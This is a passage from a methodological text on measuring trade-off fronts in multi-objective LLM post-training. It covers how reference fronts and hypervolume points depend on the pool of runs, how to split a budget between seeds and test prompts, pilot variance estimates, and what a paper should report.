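Some measures of quality compare each method with a reference front. In Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, this front comes from pooling the models of every method in the study and keeping the undominated ones. Their own method, PLC (Pareto-Lenient Consensus), tolerates a temporary loss on one objective if the others gain enough. They compare it with rewarded soups, GAPO and RiC, among others, using the inverted generational distance:

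IGD = average over reference points v of [ distance from v to the method's nearest model ]

A lower IGD is better. The seed-1 fronts of the two invented methods give a reference front of five points, and the IGD is 0.093 for the first method and 0.089 for the rival. If the team adds the first method's other two seeds to the pool, the IGD of its seed-1 front rises to 0.150. The models in that front are the same, but the luckier runs have changed the reference front. If the team scores the first method's pooled front instead, its IGD is 0.068. The rival's IGD stays at 0.089 throughout, so whether the first method wins depends on how the team uses its extra seeds.

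Any model that a method contributes to the reference front is at distance zero from it, which gives methods with many independent runs an advantage. Tan and colleagues compare fronts over six preference weightings. PLC needs a separate run for each weighting, rewarded soups need two runs for a pair of objectives, and RiC trains one model for all weightings.

Their reference point for hypervolume also depends on the pool, since it takes the worst value on each objective across all experiments. Adding runs can lower this point but never raise it. Their balanced models at eight billion parameters show how much this can matter. PLC scored 1.93 for helpfulness and 0.18 for harmlessness, and RiC scored 1.42 and −0.10. The worst values among the four multi-objective methods were −0.68 and −0.33. Measured from that point, PLC's model covers an area of 1.33 and RiC's covers 0.48, a lead of 176% for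 PLC.

The comparison also includes two models trained for a single objective, one of which scored −1.23 for harmlessness. Adding them to the pool lowers the reference point, and the areas become 3.68 for PLC and 2.37 for RiC, a lead of 55%. PLC's model beats RiC's on both objectives either way, but the size of the lead depends on which other models are in the pool. The 31.7% lead in hypervolume over RiC that Tan and colleagues report on another dataset also depends on the pool.

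Teams can avoid much of this by building the reference front from the same number of runs per method and fixing the reference point in advance. If they publish the front and the point, other researchers can later add methods without changing the old results.

### Luck that fades and luck that lasts

A model can look good because of evaluation error, when the test prompts happen to suit it, or because of a lucky training seed. Testing it on fresh prompts removes only the advantage from evaluation error.

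The formula for a single objective shows how much of a lead to expect on a new test. Let s be the standard deviation between seeds, e the standard deviation of the evaluation error, and c the expected lead for the number of runs, from the table above. If both kinds of variation are normal and independent, the best measured score lies on average

c · √(s² + e²)

above the method's mean, and the chosen model keeps a share s² / (s² + e²) of that lead on fresh prompts. With five runs, s = 4 points and e = 3 points, the winner appears to be 5.8 points above the mean. On fresh prompts, it keeps 64% of this, or 3.7 points, and loses the other 2.1.

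Testing on ten times as many prompts reduces e to about 0.95 points. The winner's apparent lead falls to 4.8 points, but 4.5 of those points are real, so the winner is a better model than the one chosen with the smaller test.

Fresh prompts don't correct for a flawed scorer, such as the reward model that gave high harmlessness scores to needless refusals. Correcting for one requires a second scorer that wasn't used in training.

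### Choosing a model and comparing methods

Choosing the luckiest run is sensible for a developer who wants to deploy a model. In the example with five runs, users get a model 3.7 points better than average. The developer only has to report its score on prompts that weren't used to choose it. Another team that trains once with the same recipe should still expect the average score, so the chosen run's score is weak evidence of how good the method is.

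A comparison of methods therefore needs equal numbers of candidates, counting seeds, preference weightings, checkpoints and rounds of tuning. The simplest way to equalise checkpoints is to save them at the same fixed steps for every method. For deployment, an equal compute budget can be fairer than an equal number of runs. By Lee and colleagues' figures, eleven runs of their method, which takes preference weights as input, use about as much compute as one scalarised front with eleven points. A developer with that budget could choose among eleven complete fronts from Lee and colleagues' method, but would have only one scalarised front.

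Using separate validation and test prompts removes the advantage that the pooled front gets from evaluation error. The team finds the undominated models on the validation prompts, then plots those models' scores on the test prompts. Some may be dominated on the test prompts, but they should stay in the plot, because dropping them would mean selecting models by their test scores. Separate prompts don't remove the advantage from a lucky seed, which affects scores on both sets.

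To show the effect of seeds, a team can report the pooled hypervolume for one run, two runs and so on. It doesn't have to train new models for each number. If m of n seeds attain a goal, the chance that a random choice of k seeds includes at least one of them is

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k seeds from n. Adding up this chance over the whole plot gives the average pooled hypervolume for k seeds. For the two invented methods, measured from (0, 0), the results are:

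| Seeds in the pool | First method | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The rival is slightly ahead with one seed and clearly behind with two or three. Pooling raises the rival's hypervolume by only 2% because its seeds give similar fronts. It raises the first method's hypervolume by 27% because that method's seeds do well on different parts of the trade-off. A pooled front can therefore make a method look better because it is inconsistent, even when both methods get the same number of runs. A developer who can do three runs and deploy models from all of them may still prefer the first method.

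The one-seed row describes a typical run, and tests on per-seed hypervolume apply to it. The three-seed row comes from a single pool, so it has no measure of spread, and three new seeds could give a noticeably different value.

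## How should a limited budget be divided between seeds, preference weights and test prompts?

Adding test prompts usually takes less compute than adding seeds or preference weightings, because scoring an answer takes far less than training a model. However, more prompts reduce only evaluation error.

### Seeds against prompts

Suppose a team trains one configuration with S seeds and tests every model on the same P prompts. The variance of the average score is roughly

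σ_seed²/S + σ_prompt²/P

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation between seeds, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation of one model's scores across prompts. Adding seeds doesn't shrink the second term, because all the models answer the same prompts. If those prompts happen to be easy, every score is too high.

With σ_seed = 0.02 and σ_prompt = 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula gives:

| Seeds | Prompts | Seed term | Prompt term | Standard error |
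|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.00009 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.000009 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000009 | 0.010 |

Ten times the prompts hardly help a team with one seed. Three more seeds help much more, but they take three more training runs.

The formula leaves out repeated answers and the possibility that some seeds do better on particular prompts. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, includes both in a study of small agents that search for a ball in a grid world. With prompts in place of the study's maps, and K answers per prompt, the variance is

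σ_seed²/S + σ_prompt²/P + σ_mix²/(S·P) + σ_answer²/(S·P·K)

where σ_mix covers the seeds' different strengths on different prompts, and σ_prompt now covers only the difficulty that all seeds share. Suppose the earlier prompt variance of 0.09 consists of 0.05 for shared difficulty, 0.01 for the seeds' different strengths and 0.03 for the sampled answers. With four seeds and 1,000 prompts, the standard error is then about 0.013, so the short formula was slightly pessimistic.

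New prompts are a better use of compute than repeated answers. With one seed, four answers to each of 1,000 prompts give a standard error of 0.0216, while one answer to each of 4,000 prompts gives 0.0206. Repeated answers are mainly useful when a team has run out of prompts.

Sampling at temperature 0 removes the answer term, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this just to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. This triples the variance between questions, so the total variance is the same as with one sampled answer per question.

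P should count independent prompts. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) looks at a mathematics test that generates many problems from each template. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.6 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.1 points with ten problems from each of ten templates.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) studies benchmarks that use language models as judges and finds that the error from a judge favouring particular systems shrinks only with more judges, not with more prompts.

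### Two methods on the same prompts

When two methods answer the same prompts, part of the prompt error cancels. An easy set of prompts raises both scores, so it has less effect on the difference. Some error remains because one method may be better at certain kinds of prompts. If r is the correlation between the two methods' scores across prompts, the variance of the difference is roughly

2·σ_seed²/S + 2·(1 − r)·σ_prompt²/P

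With four seeds per method and 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.019 if each method gets its own prompts, and 0.017 if the methods share prompts and the correlation r is 0.5. If the correlation were perfect, the seeds would still contribute 0.014.

At r = 0.5, sharing prompts halves the prompt variance. (A worked example by Miller gives a reduction of only a third, but the formula in the same paper gives a half.) The benefit can be large when comparing two finished models, where training seeds don't enter the calculation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. A difference between two such models has to reach about 11 points to be significant if the analysis ignores that both answered the same problems, 8 points if it compares them problem by problem, and 2 to 4 points if it also averages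 over many answers to each problem.

Wang also warns that repeated runs on the same questions don't show the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Similarly, an interval based on the hypervolumes of several seeds describes only what new seeds would do on the same prompts, and another set of prompts might favour the other method.

Using the same seeds for both methods may cancel some of the seed variation too. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with its own method, VEPO, using the same three seeds for each. VEPO led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on mathematics problems. The standard deviation of these leads is about 0.17, whereas the reported between-seed deviations would imply about 0.76 if the runs were independent. At 7 billion parameters, the figures are 0.26 and 0.59. These results are more encouraging than those from the competition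 entry that reused four seeds, but three seeds are too few to estimate a correlation well.

For a comparison, a team can estimate how many prompts to use before spending the rest of its budget on seeds. Let T be the cost of a training run divided by the cost of generating and scoring one answer. If the shared difficulty of the prompts cancels completely and each model answers each prompt once, the best number is about

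P = √( T · (σ_mix² + σ_answer²) / σ_seed² )

With the invented variances, the formula gives √(100·T) prompts, or 1,000 if a training run uses as much of the budget as 10,000 answers. In the HelpSteer experiment by Kim and colleagues, each full training run generated nearly 40,000 answers, and testing a model took 400. With the same variances and T = 40,000, the formula would give about 2,000 prompts, which would add only about 5% to the number of answers generated.

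### Estimating both terms from a pilot

A small pilot can supply rough values for σ_seed and σ_prompt:

1. Train a few models that differ only in their seeds, and test them all on the same prompts.
2. Subtract each model's average and each prompt's average from every score, then add back the overall average. Add up the squares of what remains and divide by (S − 1)(P − 1). This gives the leftover variance, which combines σ_mix² and σ_answer².
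3. Calculate the variance of the models' averages and subtract the leftover variance divided by P. The result estimates σ_seed².
4. Calculate the variance of the prompts' averages and subtract the leftover variance divided by S. The result estimates the shared part of σ_prompt².

Suppose four models average 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 on 200 prompts, with a leftover variance of 0.04. The variance of the averages is 0.00067, of which 0.04/200 = 0.0002 is evaluation error. Subtracting this error gives an estimate for σ_seed of √0.00047, or about 0.022, compared with 0.026 without the subtraction. The subtraction can give a negative number, which Reveron-Fonseca reports as zero. A team needs at least two answers per prompt to separate σ_mix from σ_answer.

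The estimate of σ_seed is the least certain part of a pilot. With five seeds and normally distributed scores, its 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. A team can narrow the interval by pooling the variances from several preference weightings, if scores vary across seeds by about the same amount at each one. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports a pooled figure of this kind from three seeds at each of eleven mixtures of training data. Under the same assumptions, and with independent runs, its 95% interval would run from 0.8 to 1.4 times the estimate.

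Each objective needs its own estimate of variation across seeds. In the Greek reasoning runs of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, accuracy depended heavily on the seed, but the models always reasoned in Greek and the average length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words.

The way a team summarises its results also affects how many seeds it needs. Reveron-Fonseca estimates that detecting a 10-point gap in final success takes about ten paired seeds. A yes/no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task would take about a hundred, because 76% of its variation between runs was evaluation noise. "On the front" and "dominated" are also yes/no verdicts, so they probably waste information in the same way.

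A pilot that tests only finished models may not be worth running. The pilot in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* used 2,560 model calls to plan an evaluation of 1,600, so it would be worthwhile only if the team reused its estimates. A training pilot is less wasteful, because its runs can count toward the final experiment if the settings don't change.

### Counting the runs

The number of training runs is the number of methods times the runs per front times the number of seeds. Three scalarised methods with five preference weightings and five seeds need 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 runs. A single method that interpolates between two endpoints needs 2 × 5 = 10 runs, although the team still has to test every point it plots. A single model that takes preference weights as input needs one run per seed, or five in total.

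A team that can't afford 75 runs could use fewer weightings or repeat only some of them:

| Design | Runs per method | Runs for three methods | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five weightings, five seeds | 25 | 75 | Five weightings describe the front well enough |
| Three weightings, eight seeds | 24 | 72 | The front is smooth between the three weightings |
| Five weightings, with five seeds for the ends and middle and one for the others | 17 | 51 | Seeds matter about as much at the two unrepeated weightings |

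Using three weightings instead of five makes the estimate of each point more precise. With σ_seed = 0.02, the seed part of each point's standard error falls from 0.009 to 0.007. But if all the runs are independent, both designs estimate the average over the whole front about equally precisely, because they use nearly the same number of runs. So the change is worthwhile only if the claim is about particular points.

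Repeating the runs at the ends and middle of the front with different seeds shows how much the front varies between seeds, as in the code study by Zheng and colleagues. The two unrepeated points have only one run each, so they should not be included in a hypervolume for each seed.

Kim and colleagues' method, PALM, reduces the number of preference weightings by choosing them during the search. With four objectives, their largest grid had 14,911 candidate weightings, and PALM trained models for only 11 or 12 of them. With two objectives and a grid of 13, it avoided only 20% of the runs on average. The chosen weightings can change with the seed, which makes it hard to measure the spread across seeds at any one point.

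### Varying several sources of randomness at once

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible in every run. This can seem wasteful, because the runs then differ more from each other. But if a team holds one source fixed, all its runs share the same good or bad luck from that source, and averaging can't remove it. If the shared source accounts for a fraction q of the variance v between fully independent runs, the average over S runs has variance

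q·v + (1 − q)·v/S

With v = 0.0004, q = 0.5 and five runs, the standard error is 0.015, compared with 0.009 if everything varies. The team would estimate a standard error of only 0.006 from the spread between its runs, so it would not notice the problem.

Bouthillier and colleagues found that, on five smaller machine-learning tasks, averaging any number of runs that differed only in their initial parameters was no better than averaging about two fully independent repeats. Varying everything except hyperparameter tuning was as good as 2 to 100 such repeats, depending on the task. A hundred runs of this kind took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when the tuning was repeated for each run.

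The approach assumes that a team wants to know how reliable the whole procedure is and doesn't need to know which source causes the variation. Varying the adapter's initial values, the data order and the sampled answers together takes no extra compute per front, but retraining the reward models does.

### Can a smaller model stand in for a larger one?

Piloting on a smaller model saves the most compute, but it relies on seeds mattering about as much at both sizes. The evidence for this is mixed. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the standard deviation across three seeds under GRPO was 0.46 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.44 at 7 billion. Under VEPO, it fell from 0.60 to 0.40. In the code study, the share of solved problems also varied somewhat less in the larger model.

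Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, instead found that DPO's standard deviation across seeds on school mathematics problems rose from 0.61 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.01 at 3 billion. The first figure comes from three seeds and the second from two, so chance could easily explain the difference. Another set of five DPO runs in the same study, also at 1.5 billion, had a standard deviation of 2.27.

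*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models pre-trained from different seeds. The larger models became more alike again late in training, but the smaller ones did not. A pilot on a small model might therefore overstate the variation in a larger one, although the study did not measure scores after fine-tuning.

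The spread across seeds may also depend on the training method, so a pilot with one method may give the wrong number of seeds for another, even at the same model size. In *PRIOR* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.19 points over three seeds after one kind of initial fine-tuning and 1.08 after another. The ratio of the two is just below the 6.2 needed for significance with three seeds each. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, the pooled standard deviation ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 across three models and five training procedures.

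A small pilot also can't reliably show which method is better. Li found that SimPO, a variant of DPO, was the worst of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.7%, and the best at 7 billion, with 85.8%. A pilot is still useful for finding bugs. In Li's first experiments, the program that shuffled the data did not receive the seed, so runs with different seeds were identical. This is probably why some of the 7-billion-parameter results have a reported spread of zero.

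When a model is too expensive to retrain, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests measuring how much the score varies over the last few checkpoints of one run instead. This takes no extra training, but it assumes that fluctuations within a run are a good guide to differences between runs.

### What guidance on error bars covers

Current guidance for language-model evaluation mostly concerns finished models. Miller recommends reporting a standard error with each score, comparing models question by question, and planning the number of questions in advance. For related questions, such as several about the same text, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group as a unit. On one reading test, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements such methods.

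These error bars cover the choice of questions and the sampling of answers, but not training seeds. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also covers prompt wording. Under its planning method, the budget goes to new questions first, then to alternative wordings when the questions run out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60% too small.

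### What a paper should report

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* is a good model for the wording. It gives the number of runs and the formula for the standard deviation, and states that the resulting figures are neither confidence intervals nor significance tests. For a trade-off front, a paper should report:

- the number of training seeds at each point, what the seed changed, and what all the runs shared, such as a reward model or a starting model
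- which points came from the same training run, and which runs shared a seed
- the number of independent test prompts, the answers per prompt and the sampling temperature, and whether all methods used the same prompts
- what each error bar covers and how many runs it is based on
- how the team chose the preference weights, checkpoints and hyperparameters, and how many candidates it tried for each method
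- any failed or excluded runs
- the scaling of the objectives and the reference point for the hypervolume, and whether the team fixed them before seeing the results
- every model's score on every objective, with its seed and preference weights
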